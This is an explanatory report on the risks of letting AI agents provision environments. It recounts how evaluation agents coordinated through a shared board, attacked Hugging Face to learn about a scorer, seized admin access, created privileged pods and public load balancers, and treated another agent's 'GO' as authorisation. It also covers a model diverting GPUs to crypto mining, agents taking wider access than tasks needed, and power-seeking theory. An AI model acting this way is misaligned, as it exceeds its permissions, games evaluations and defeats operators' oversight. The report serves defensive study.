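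Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before either company knew where the agents came from. Hugging Face said an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site.

The last episode took place inside OpenAI on 19 July. Agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to regain administrator access to the service. During the same run, agents gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster and created a privileged pod. They also obtained cloud credentials and used them to create public load balancers.

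A public load balancer accepts traffic from the internet and distributes it among the machines behind it. OpenAI assessed that these load balancers potentially exposed a limited part of its sandbox infrastructure. They opened a way in, besides the way out that the relays had given agents. Restrictions on egress alone may not prevent this, because the connection starts outside.

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff terminated six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by models, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Agents may have created more than staff removed then. OpenAI's timeline also lists the deletion of agent-created pods and storage volumes the previous afternoon, and the two administrator accounts from June date from before the package service was rebuilt.

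### What the connections made possible

Separate sandboxes are supposed to keep one agent's discovery or mistake from affecting the others. The board made each discovery available to every agent that read the posts. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers on the morning of 11 July and another posted a working copy, hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. They think the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

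Agents used the board to send instructions as well as information. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments posted while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent. Other agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks, and some volunteers agreed because the results would help the group.

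OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its task didn't authorise this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead, although no person had approved anything.

The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and they weren't a random sample. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find the board. An operator therefore can't judge the safety of a set of environments by how a typical agent behaves, because a few agents with unsolved tasks and large reasoning budgets may find a path that the others can then use.

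### Where the accounts agree and differ

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research agree that agents communicated without permission, that many of them knew the attack was outside their task, and that the attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the evaluation. The three organizations describe the motive differently.

OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from a program. Within hours of starting the main board, agents had found a shortcut that produced the flag for any task. They didn't trust the shortcut, because a published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped Hugging Face might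 hold records showing how to get around this check.

The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
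| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail and warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might read another agent's records to find an answer, to learn how the scorer had judged it, or both.

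OpenAI's account is also consistent with the scorer having influenced the agents. The company describes agents that continued the attack days after they had the correct flag, because they believed the flag alone wouldn't be enough. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis. In both, the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

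How well some remedies work depends on the agent's motive. Hiding solutions would do little to deter an agent that wants to study the scorer, and publishing the scoring rules would do little to deter one that wants the answers. But either motive gives an agent a reason to seek wider network access, so the case for limiting that access doesn't depend on which account is right.

The accounts also give different impressions of how much the agents restrained themselves. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to join the attack, including one that called it "clearly unethical". It also describes one agent rejecting another's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset. Wijk and colleagues found such cases too, but concluded that ethical doubts very rarely limited what agents did. An operator couldn't have relied on these refusals, because on 11 July over 90% of the 533 agents then active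 on the board joined the attack.

Only part of this account has outside confirmation. OpenAI limited the joint investigation to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI is the only detailed source for the notes and relays of May and for the pods and load balancers of 19 July.

Even within that period, the investigators depended on OpenAI for their data. They spent six days at its offices and took no payment, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Because the transcripts were long, the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They acknowledge that it made errors and that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

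The count of agents is better supported. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 board messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their data wrote well over 95% of the messages. The figures of 1,200 and 700 cover only the main board and the attack on Hugging Face, so they exclude the agents that created pods and load balancers at OpenAI on 19 July.

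### What the incident shows about provisioning

The agents had no permission to create pods, accounts or load balancers. They first obtained administrator credentials, which make creating these routine. An agent given administrator access by its operator could do the same without breaking into anything, so the incident is good evidence of what control-plane access makes possible.

The incident is weak evidence of how often an agent would misuse a permission it legitimately held. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI ran the evaluation without the safeguards it uses for customers, and many of the tasks may have been impossible. In an evaluation built after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise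 infrastructure. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it is a reason not to assume that an ordinary coding agent would behave as the models did in July.

The incident also doesn't show that the agents would have behaved better with permission to provision sandboxes. In May they lacked a file or a website, and in July they lacked a solvable task or a way past the scorer. A new sandbox with the same network access would have supplied none of these. The May examples do fit the concern, raised in the argument for granting permission, that an agent may improvise if it can't get what its task requires. But the better remedy there would have been to supply the file or let the agent stop.

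The incident shows that refusing agents permission to provision sandboxes doesn't keep their environments apart. Ordinary software created every sandbox the agents started in. The message board needed only a service they could all write to and a credential for it, and whoever configured the sandboxes supplied both. An administrator who put the same credential in a template would repeat the mistake in every environment created from it, whether a harness or an agent requested the environment.

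Permission to provision could still make such a network worse. The agents in May and July could use only the sandboxes that OpenAI gave them, plus whatever they took over. An agent with a quota of 50 environments could add 50 more to the same shared service. It could also keep one running after its session ended, so that a later agent could find what it had left there. Neither step requires a break-in, and checking each new environment separately would reveal nothing wrong.

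### How OpenAI changed its networks

OpenAI's first measures were broad. On 20 July it blocked its research sandboxes from using the package service, and it later removed the service from that system. It also denied all outbound traffic from the sandboxes at first, and deleted the private links between them and the web cache. It required every workload to run in a small virtual machine and introduced controls to prevent the creation of internet-facing load balancers.

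In a later account of its safeguards, OpenAI adds that it paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload before allowing it to resume. The company describes the cost and the delays to its research as "great".

In its permanent design, OpenAI assumes that an attacker or an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine. It acknowledges that denying workloads direct internet access was insufficient when they could reach shared services with "transitive paths" to the outside. It now restricts outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations and tries to close the indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private links. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster have separate controls that limit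 what a high-risk workload can reach, so one failure shouldn't be enough to let it out.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, expanded its monitoring, and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when nobody is using them.

OpenAI doesn't match each change to an event, but most of them correspond to something the agents had built:

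| What the agents created or connected | When | Change that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the package service | From 12 May | Removal of the package service; isolation or replacement of other shared services |
| Relay applications on Hugging Face | 26 May | Approved destinations only; no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk workloads |
| Privileged pods in OpenAI's cluster | 19 July | Virtual machines for untrusted code; fewer standing privileges |
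| Public load balancers | 19 July | A block on creating them; workloads can't change their own network boundaries |

The rule in the last row matters most for provisioning, because a network limit is of little use if the code it confines can change it. OpenAI is adding technical controls to prevent workloads and compromised services from modifying their own network boundaries or creating new outbound paths. On 19 July, agents with the right credentials could change the network around them, and no independent control prevented the load balancers from being created.

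If an agent can create environments, the rule has to cover those environments as well as the agent's own sandbox. The testing agent in the earlier example never edits its network settings, but it gets the same effect as opening its own connection by requesting a Fedora sandbox with internet access and sharing a storage volume with it. A control plane that applied OpenAI's rule to both sandboxes together would refuse either the request or the shared volume, because the combination would give the agent a path to the internet that it didn't have before.

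The block on public load balancers is easier to enforce because it doesn't depend on who makes the request or why. Research sandboxes rarely need to accept connections from the internet, so the operator can forbid them outright without disrupting much work. Outbound access is harder to forbid because many tasks need to download packages or read web pages.

OpenAI has kept one shared service for this purpose, a cached internet service. High-risk workloads may use it if a specific workflow needs it, and other research workloads may use it to fetch live pages with approval in each case. If the service only returns copies it already holds, an agent can't use it to send anything out. Live fetching sends a request to an outside site, so its safety depends on which requests the service forwards. In May, agents used the web cache to set up the relay applications on Hugging Face.

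## Acquiring more computing resources than the task needs

The agents in the July incident took over other people's machines, mostly to reach something else. An agent that is allowed to provision machines can accumulate them without breaking into anything. Running many machines costs money and crowds out other work, even if no network connects them.

Resource acquisition means gaining control of computing resources that the agent didn't have when its task began. These include processors, memory, storage and environments, as well as the money or credits that pay for them. Most of it is ordinary: the testing agent acquires a resource each time it requests a Fedora sandbox. A sudden rise in an agent's use of computing power could come from any of four causes:

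- Authorised scaling. The work grows, and the agent takes more resources under a permission meant to cover them.
- A runaway loop. The agent has permission to make each request, but it keeps repeating the request when the work doesn't call for it.
- Diversion. The agent puts resources it already holds to a use that nobody approved.
- Acquisition from outside. The agent gets resources from someone other than its operator, by opening an account, paying for a service or taking over a machine.

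Authorised scaling can be very large. *Let It Flow*, a 2025 technical report by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a system called ROCK that creates and schedules sandboxes for training agents, up to tens of thousands at once. A companion system, ROLL, switches graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training) between running the agent and updating the model. An increase in computing resources or a change in their use is therefore not suspicious in itself.

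In a May 2026 case, someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network that runs mostly on small rented servers. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It then submitted the same set-up file repeatedly, which duplicated all of these resources. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. By community estimates, a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

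The agent made two separate mistakes when it overestimated what the scan needed and repeated its request. Nothing in InfoQ's account suggests that it requested the machines for anything other than the scan.

The ways an agent can acquire outside computing resources range from harmless to criminal. An agent that opens one of Cloudflare's temporary accounts uses a service that the company offers to agents, while the relay applications that agents set up on Hugging Face in May used other people's credentials. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an extreme case, a hypothetical system that earns and spends its own funds to keep itself running, with no fixed human sponsor.

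### How spawning multiplies

The DN42 agent repeated one request. Growth is much faster when each new environment can create more environments. Suppose that each one starts five others, that this continues for four generations, and that an environment costs $0.10 an hour:

| Generation | New environments | Total running | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $0.10 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | $0.60 |
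| 2 | 25 | 31 | $3.10 |
| 3 | 125 | 156 | $15.60 |
| 4 | 625 | 781 | $78.10 |

If each environment takes ten minutes to start five more, all 781 are running after 40 minutes. Left running for a day, they cost about $1,874. A fifth generation would bring the total to 3,906 environments and the cost to $390.60 an hour.

A cap on each environment's size doesn't bound this total. Halving the size might halve the cost of four generations to $39.05 an hour, but a fifth generation would then raise it to $195.30. A cap of five new environments per parent doesn't bound the total either, because the calculation already assumes that limit.

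A shared cap of 20 environments limits the total if the control plane counts every descendant against it. The first environment starts its five, those five start 14 more, and the control plane refuses every further request. The cost can't exceed $2 an hour, however many generations the agents attempt.

The shared cap limits how many environments can run at once, but not the total number agents can create. Agents could delete old environments and create thousands of new ones in a day without holding more than 20 at once. With hourly pricing, the bill would stay under $48 a day. But each creation also adds load to the control plane, and Amazon's engineers found that control planes can fail under a burst of requests.

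In practice, the number of environments an agent starts would vary, so growth depends on the average number that each environment starts, *m*. If *m* is below 1, the process dies out, and the expected total is 1/(1 − *m*). An *m* of 0.8 produces five environments in all, on average. If *m* is above 1, the process can keep growing until an external limit stops it. A new model that starts an average of 1.2 environments where its predecessor started 0.8 would seem only slightly more active in any single sandbox, but without a shared cap its total could grow without limit.

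### Telling the cases apart

The four causes leave traces in different places:

| Case | Operator's creation log | Operator's bill | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised scaling | New environments that match parts of the work | Rises | Use falls when the work ends |
| Runaway loop | Many nearly identical requests | Rises | Environments sit idle or repeat the same work |
| Diversion | Nothing new | Little immediate change | Programs that the task doesn't need; unexpected traffic |
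| Acquisition from outside | Nothing | Often nothing | Traffic to an outside provider; unfamiliar credentials |

For the first two, the creation log is more useful than the bill because it is available sooner. InfoQ notes that AWS records a machine's creation within minutes, while billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. A bill also doesn't identify who was responsible. InfoQ describes another case in which a three-person agency was charged $14,000 in one day because attackers had stolen its access keys. The agency couldn't have distinguished the theft from an agent stuck in a loop by looking at the total alone.

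The price of a machine also doesn't show how much access it gives an agent, so a budget check would not catch overly broad access. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that the same approved request, at the same cost, can produce a machine that may only read the task's data or one attached to a much broader service identity.

A quota stops an agent that keeps creating sandboxes in a loop, but it doesn't stop an agent from diverting resources it already has to other uses or acquiring more from outside the operator's control plane.

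Motive is harder to establish than cause. The agent's recorded reasoning and reruns of the task under different conditions may help. If an agent takes extra machines only when its work is slow, it is probably taking them to speed up the work. If it keeps collecting them after the work is finished, or after being told it has enough, a drive for resources becomes more plausible, although a faulty stopping rule could have the same effect.

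### The ROME case

The best-known report of diversion comes from the same Alibaba team. The team was developing ROME, an agent model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed internal systems, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, such as a configuration error or an outside attack, but the violations recurred across several runs with no clear timing pattern. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting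 the steps that led to the traffic.

The agent used GPU capacity meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. No prompt had asked for either action, and the team judged that the tasks didn't require them. The first warning came from the firewall, not the training results. A log of new environments would not have shown the mining either, because the GPUs were already allocated.

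The team then created training examples that contained hidden security traps, along with safe ways to complete them. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.

The passage on the incident doesn't state how many GPUs the agent diverted, how long the mining lasted or whether it earned anything. It doesn't identify the tasks or describe how the training program scored them, and it reproduces none of the logs. ROCK is supposed to restrict each sandbox's network access, but the passage doesn't explain why this failed to stop the traffic.

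It is also unclear which model did the mining. News reports named ROME, and the passage mentions reinforcement learning. But the passage appears in the part of the technical report about preparing training data, which the team produced using several language models.

In March 2026, a post on X attributed to Alibaba gave a milder account, in which a model that was supposed to investigate unusual processor use on a server instead simulated a mining program so that it would have something suspicious to find. According to the post, this happened inside an isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside it. That is hard to reconcile with firewall alerts about outbound traffic, unless the post and the technical report describe different events.

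### A side effect or a drive for resources

The team called the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training, a phrase that fits two quite different explanations.

One explanation is that the mining had no purpose and was a by-product of reward optimisation. When an attempt scores well, reinforcement learning can strengthen the useless actions in it along with the useful ones. An agent that tries many commands might therefore keep a harmful habit because the score didn't penalise it.

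The other explanation is that the agent had learned money or computing power is useful and tried to get some. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to safety researchers' warnings about "convergent instrumental goals", intermediate goals that help with almost any final goal.

The published facts slightly favour the side-effect explanation. Mining used computing power and could have helped with a task only if the agent had then spent the proceeds on that task. The team reports no such spending. Logs in which the agent planned to use the money would support the instrumental explanation, as would more frequent mining in tasks where resources were short. A side effect would be more likely if the mining appeared equally often whatever the task and became more common after attempts that happened to succeed.

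### The argument that most goals favour gaining resources

The instrumental explanation draws on an argument older than today's language models. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Applied to computing resources, it has four premises:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses actions by how well they serve it.
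2. For most goals, more computing power or money improves the chance of success.
3. The extra resources are worth more to the agent than they cost it to get.
4. Nothing in the agent's goal or training counts against getting them.

If all four premises are true, the agent will tend to seek resources whatever its final goal is, even if nobody trained it to want them. Omohundro thought designers could counteract this tendency, so the fourth premise is partly under their control.

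The second premise looks weak for a limited task. Once the testing agent has results from its four systems, a hundred more sandboxes add almost nothing. Bostrom replied to this kind of objection in *Superintelligence* (2014) by arguing that an agent with a finite goal might keep using resources to become more certain it had achieved the goal. The July incident is a partial example, since some agents that already had the correct flag kept attacking because they doubted it would be enough. Bostrom's reply is weaker for an agent that stops when its result is good enough.

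Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the second premise a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between states and receives rewards, and they defined the power of a state *s* as:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R is a randomly drawn reward function, and R(*s*) is the reward it assigns to state *s*. V\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent could collect from *s* onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the random reward functions, and the fraction in front puts the results on a common scale. A state has high power if an agent in it could do well under many different goals.

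Suppose an agent cares only about its final state and must choose between two doors. One leads to a single final state, and the other to a choice of three. If the rewards of the four states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state has a 1/4 chance of being the best, so the second door is the better choice with probability 3/4. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions. Money and machines usually give an agent more options.

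The theorem is about optimal policies, meaning strategies that no other strategy can beat, and Turner and his coauthors cautioned that trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner later raised a deeper problem in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reward changes how a model behaves during training, but the resulting model may not be trying to obtain it, so knowing which strategy would earn the most reward doesn't tell us what the trained model will do.

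Developers also don't choose goals at random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that goals are random, and still found no general bias towards acquiring resources. He did find a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, which is close to what Turner and colleagues had proved.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) answers part of this criticism. It considers only the goals an agent could have learned from its training, and proves under simplifying assumptions that in a new situation the agent would probably avoid being shut down. But the proof assumes that training gives the agent a goal, which is part of what Turner questions, and it covers shutdown, not computing power.

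The argument is therefore a reason to watch for resource-seeking, not a forecast that trained agents will do it. An operator can justify a shared cap without settling whether they will, because the cap limits an agent stuck in a loop and an agent deliberately accumulating machines equally. After the control plane refuses a request, a looping agent will probably send the same request again, while an agent that values extra machines has a reason to look elsewhere, either in capacity it already holds or with an outside provider.

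### Whether agents can obtain computing power

Researchers have mostly tested agents' ability to acquire computing resources as one part of autonomous replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, has 20 families of tasks, some of which involve obtaining money or computing power. The best of five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the families. On the hardest versions, the number fell to nine. Models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks.

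Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems could copy themselves and reported that 11 of 32 did. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates their study as weak evidence that agents can replicate autonomously and *RepliBench* as weak evidence that they can't. Neither study showed an agent sustaining itself without human help through a realistic series of challenges, such as acquiring resources and expanding its computing power.

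*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, leaves out the step that matters most here, acquiring computing power, because access to money and outside suppliers is hard to simulate. It also allows only one generation of copies per task, so it can't measure the kind of growth in the spawning calculation.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that is closer to provisioning. In one scenario, the agent must keep an AI service balanced as demand changes. In another, an automated process periodically shrinks the agent's deployed services to reclaim resources. The researchers test whether the agent responds by replicating itself, and they count disregard for quotas among the risks. A positive result would need careful interpretation, because an agent that adds copies to keep its service running may only be doing its assigned job too zealously.

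The success rates from 2025 are also out of date. Agents have since become much more capable, and the identity checks that stopped some of them don't apply to Cloudflare's temporary accounts, though these run only small programs. The July incident shows that some agents can obtain outside computing power. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) counts compromised accounts at four services, but a single incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

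Tests of ability also don't show how much an agent takes when nobody pushes it to take more. A simple experiment would be to give the testing agent a quota of 20 sandboxes and a job that needs four, and count how many it creates.

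## How permission to create environments can lead to wider access

A quota limits how many environments an agent holds, but not what the code inside them can reach. An agent with a quota of 20 sandboxes could gain access to a customer database by creating just one, if it could assign that sandbox an identity the database accepts.

Privilege creep is the gradual growth of an agent's effective access beyond what anyone decided to grant. Effective access includes the agent's own permissions and whatever it can do indirectly, through the environments it can create, the service identities it can give them and the systems that act on its requests. An operator can look up the agent's own permissions in a list, but indirect access is harder to find because it depends on how people have configured the systems around the agent.

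Suppose the testing agent is allowed to create sandboxes in a part of a cluster that also holds a release service, whose identity has permission to download private packages and publish new versions to customers. A test fails because the Fedora sandbox can't download a private package, so the agent creates a second sandbox under the release service's identity, and the test passes. The agent only needed to download a package, but code in the new sandbox can also publish software. One administrator let the agent create sandboxes and another gave the release service its identity, but neither decided that the agent should be able to publish.

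Access can also widen without any action by the agent. If an administrator later lets the release service delete old packages, every sandbox that runs under that service's identity can delete them too. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* similarly notes that a wildcard permission covers every type of object in a cluster, including types added later.

### Exploits, delegation and confused deputies

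An exploit uses a software flaw to do something the system's rules forbid. In privilege creep, every component follows its rules, so the operator has to change the permissions rather than patch a flaw. During the July 2026 incident, agents created privileged workloads mainly through exploits, because they had first broken into the systems that let them do so.

Creep differs from delegation only in that nobody decided to grant the access. If a release manager had considered the testing agent's work and chosen to let it publish, the agent would have the same access as in the example, but that would be delegation. To identify creep, an auditor therefore needs to know what people meant to grant as well as which permissions the agent has.

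A third possibility is the confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

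Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. He proposed using a capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no ordinary user had one for the billing file.

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes the modern form, in which someone without permission for an action gets a "more-privileged entity" to perform it. The requester's own access may stay the same, but the testing agent ends up controlling a sandbox with wider access than the agent had before.

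Both problems can occur together. A harness that uses its own powerful credential to create sandboxes is much like Tymshare's compiler. If it accepts any identity the agent names without checking whether the agent should have it, it becomes a confused deputy and causes access creep.

The compiler's code was correct when it was written, but according to Hardy it became wrong when staff gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory. To notice this, someone would have had to re-examine every case where the compiler wrote a file. An operator who gives a service identity one more permission has a similar check to do, because the change affects every agent that can create an environment under that identity.

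### How an environment's settings confer access

Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, which are named groups of objects. An administrator can give someone permission to create workloads in one namespace and nothing elsewhere. That looks like a narrow grant, but Kubernetes warns that it implicitly includes access to much of what the namespace contains:

| Setting | What choosing it can confer |
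|---|---|
| Identity | The permissions of any service account in the namespace |
| Storage | The secrets, configuration and storage volumes that a pod can mount |
| Network | Services that the network rules open to workloads with certain labels |

A service account is Kubernetes' term for a service identity. A pod can run under any service account in its namespace, so anyone who can create pods there can indirectly use all of them. Similarly, a person or agent without permission to read a secret directly, such as a password or key, can get it by creating a pod that mounts it.

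Kubernetes separates storage volumes from claims, which are requests for storage. A user who can create any volume can create one that exposes the host machine's file system, so Kubernetes recommends that trusted administrators create volumes and that other users only submit claims. Agent Sandbox divides the work the same way between templates and claims.

Network access can widen more indirectly. Kubernetes network rules often select workloads by their labels or their namespace's labels, so someone who can edit a namespace's labels may gain access to services that an administrator meant to keep closed, without changing a network rule. In some clusters, the same edit can also loosen the security policy for every pod in the namespace.

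Because of these indirect grants, Kubernetes advises that "boundaries within a namespace should be considered weak" and recommends separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust. In the earlier example, moving the release service to another namespace would have prevented the testing agent from choosing the release service's identity.

The warning covers pods and any object that manages pods, so it applies to an agent that can create Sandboxes directly in Agent Sandbox, but not to one that can only submit claims.

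AWS has a similar arrangement for the machines it rents out. A role is a set of permissions that a machine or service can take on. Whoever launches a machine can attach a role to it, and programs on the machine then get temporary credentials with that role's permissions. AWS gives the example of Alice, who isn't allowed to do anything in S3, AWS's file storage service. If she can give another service a role that allows S3 actions, that service can perform them on her behalf.

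### What the built-in rules check

Both platforms have rules against this kind of escalation, but the rules check different things.

Kubernetes applies attenuation to the writing of roles, so a user generally can't give a new role permissions that the user doesn't already have. There are two exceptions. The "escalate" permission lets a user write a role with wider access than their own, and the "bind" permission lets a user assign such a role to someone.

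This rule wouldn't have stopped the testing agent, because the agent created a pod under an account that could already publish instead of writing a role that included publishing. Kubernetes doesn't compare that account's permissions with the agent's when the agent creates the pod. An operator who has seen the rule block an overly broad role could easily, and wrongly, conclude that nothing the agent creates can have more permissions than the agent itself.

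Before a user can attach a role to a machine, AWS instead checks for a permission called PassRole, which an administrator can restrict to particular roles. AWS would refuse the testing agent's request if the agent didn't have permission to pass the release role. If it did, AWS wouldn't also require the agent to hold the role's permissions itself. AWS leaves it to the administrator, who "should make sure" that users can't pass roles with more permissions than the users ought to have.

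The approval rule is useful because it lets an operator give an agent's environment access that the agent itself lacks, but its safety depends on the list of approved roles. AWS warns that a wildcard in this list lets a user pass any role in the account. It also suggests approving roles by the beginning of their names, so that administrators don't need to update the list for each new role. This can also widen access over time. If an agent may pass any role whose name starts with "test-", and a colleague later creates a powerful role called "test-production-backup", the agent can use it immediately.

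An approved role is also easy to overlook afterwards, because passing a role doesn't produce its own log entry. A reviewer has to find the entry for the machine's creation and read which role the machine received.

### Credentials that come with the environment

An agent may use whatever credentials are already in its environment rather than choose an identity. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, uses the term "ambient authority" for credentials, network access and system privileges that any program in the environment can use without asking for them.

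Goel, who works at Microsoft, describes a sandboxed agent that can start automated build and release jobs. The jobs run outside the sandbox, often with production credentials and permission to deploy software. If the agent can also write the scripts that these jobs run, it can run its own code in an environment with wider privileges, however tightly its sandbox is confined. It can do this without creating an environment in the control plane's sense.

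A small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 tested four such risks. Goel ran each scenario ten times without a countermeasure and ten times with one, and counted the runs in which the agent did something beyond its task:

| Scenario | Without countermeasure | With countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a command line when file tools would do | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Follows instructions planted in a file | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
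| Accesses secrets left in the environment | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs a script that sends secrets out | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In the third scenario, the countermeasure was to remove the secrets before the agent started. The agent still completed its task every time, which suggests it hadn't needed them. This result matters most for provisioning because it supports creating environments without credentials by default, as Agent Sandbox does. However, an agent that can create a second environment and choose that environment's identity can regain what the operator removed from the first.

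Ten runs are too few to show that the countermeasure removed the risk. If it left a 25% failure rate, ten runs would still have about a 6% chance of showing no failures. The scenarios were also artificial, and Goel doesn't offer the rates as estimates for real deployments. Goel also cites the ROME case as an example of inherited credentials, but Alibaba's team mainly reported an agent repurposing GPUs it already had.

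### Recorded cases

OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model describes an early case of a model gaining wider access by starting a container. During a security exercise, the container the model was supposed to work on failed to start. Because of a configuration mistake, the model could reach the interface that managed the exercise's containers. It used the interface to start a new copy of the container and obtained the answer that way. The interface gave the model an administrator's authority over containers, which nobody had intended. Today's agents are far more capable, so the case is mainly useful as a simple illustration of how an agent can gain access through a management interface it can reach.

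The more recent *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a research model built to work on one task for very long periods. OpenAI paused the model's internal use after it acted outside its limits, then added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. To test the monitor, staff replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Two of the missed actions involved wider access.

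In one replay, the model started a second session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside its own session to use a command-line tool for Linear, a service that tracks software projects. It gave the new session more access than the job required. According to OpenAI, an ordinary session would have worked. The agent in Goel's first scenario similarly used a more powerful tool than necessary. If the original session was more restricted than the new one, the model created a session with more authority than its own, which is the reverse of attenuation.

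In another replay, the model noticed that a resource it expected was missing. It then logged in to other running pods that belonged to the employee it was working for, and tried but failed to enter other employees' pods. OpenAI says the model had no good reason to do this. The model was most likely using the employee's own access, which covered all of that employee's pods and nobody else's. That access is reasonable for the employee, but much too wide for an agent working on one task.

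Neither action did much harm, but the replays show that an agent may take wider access than it needs even when a narrower option would work. An operator setting limits therefore can't assume that an agent will use only the access its task requires. Because the replays were of selected failures, they don't show how often a model would do such things in normal use.

The Kiro case concerns production systems. It is a dispute over the part that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, played in an AWS outage in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the Financial Times report that made the case public, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that Kiro had determined it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

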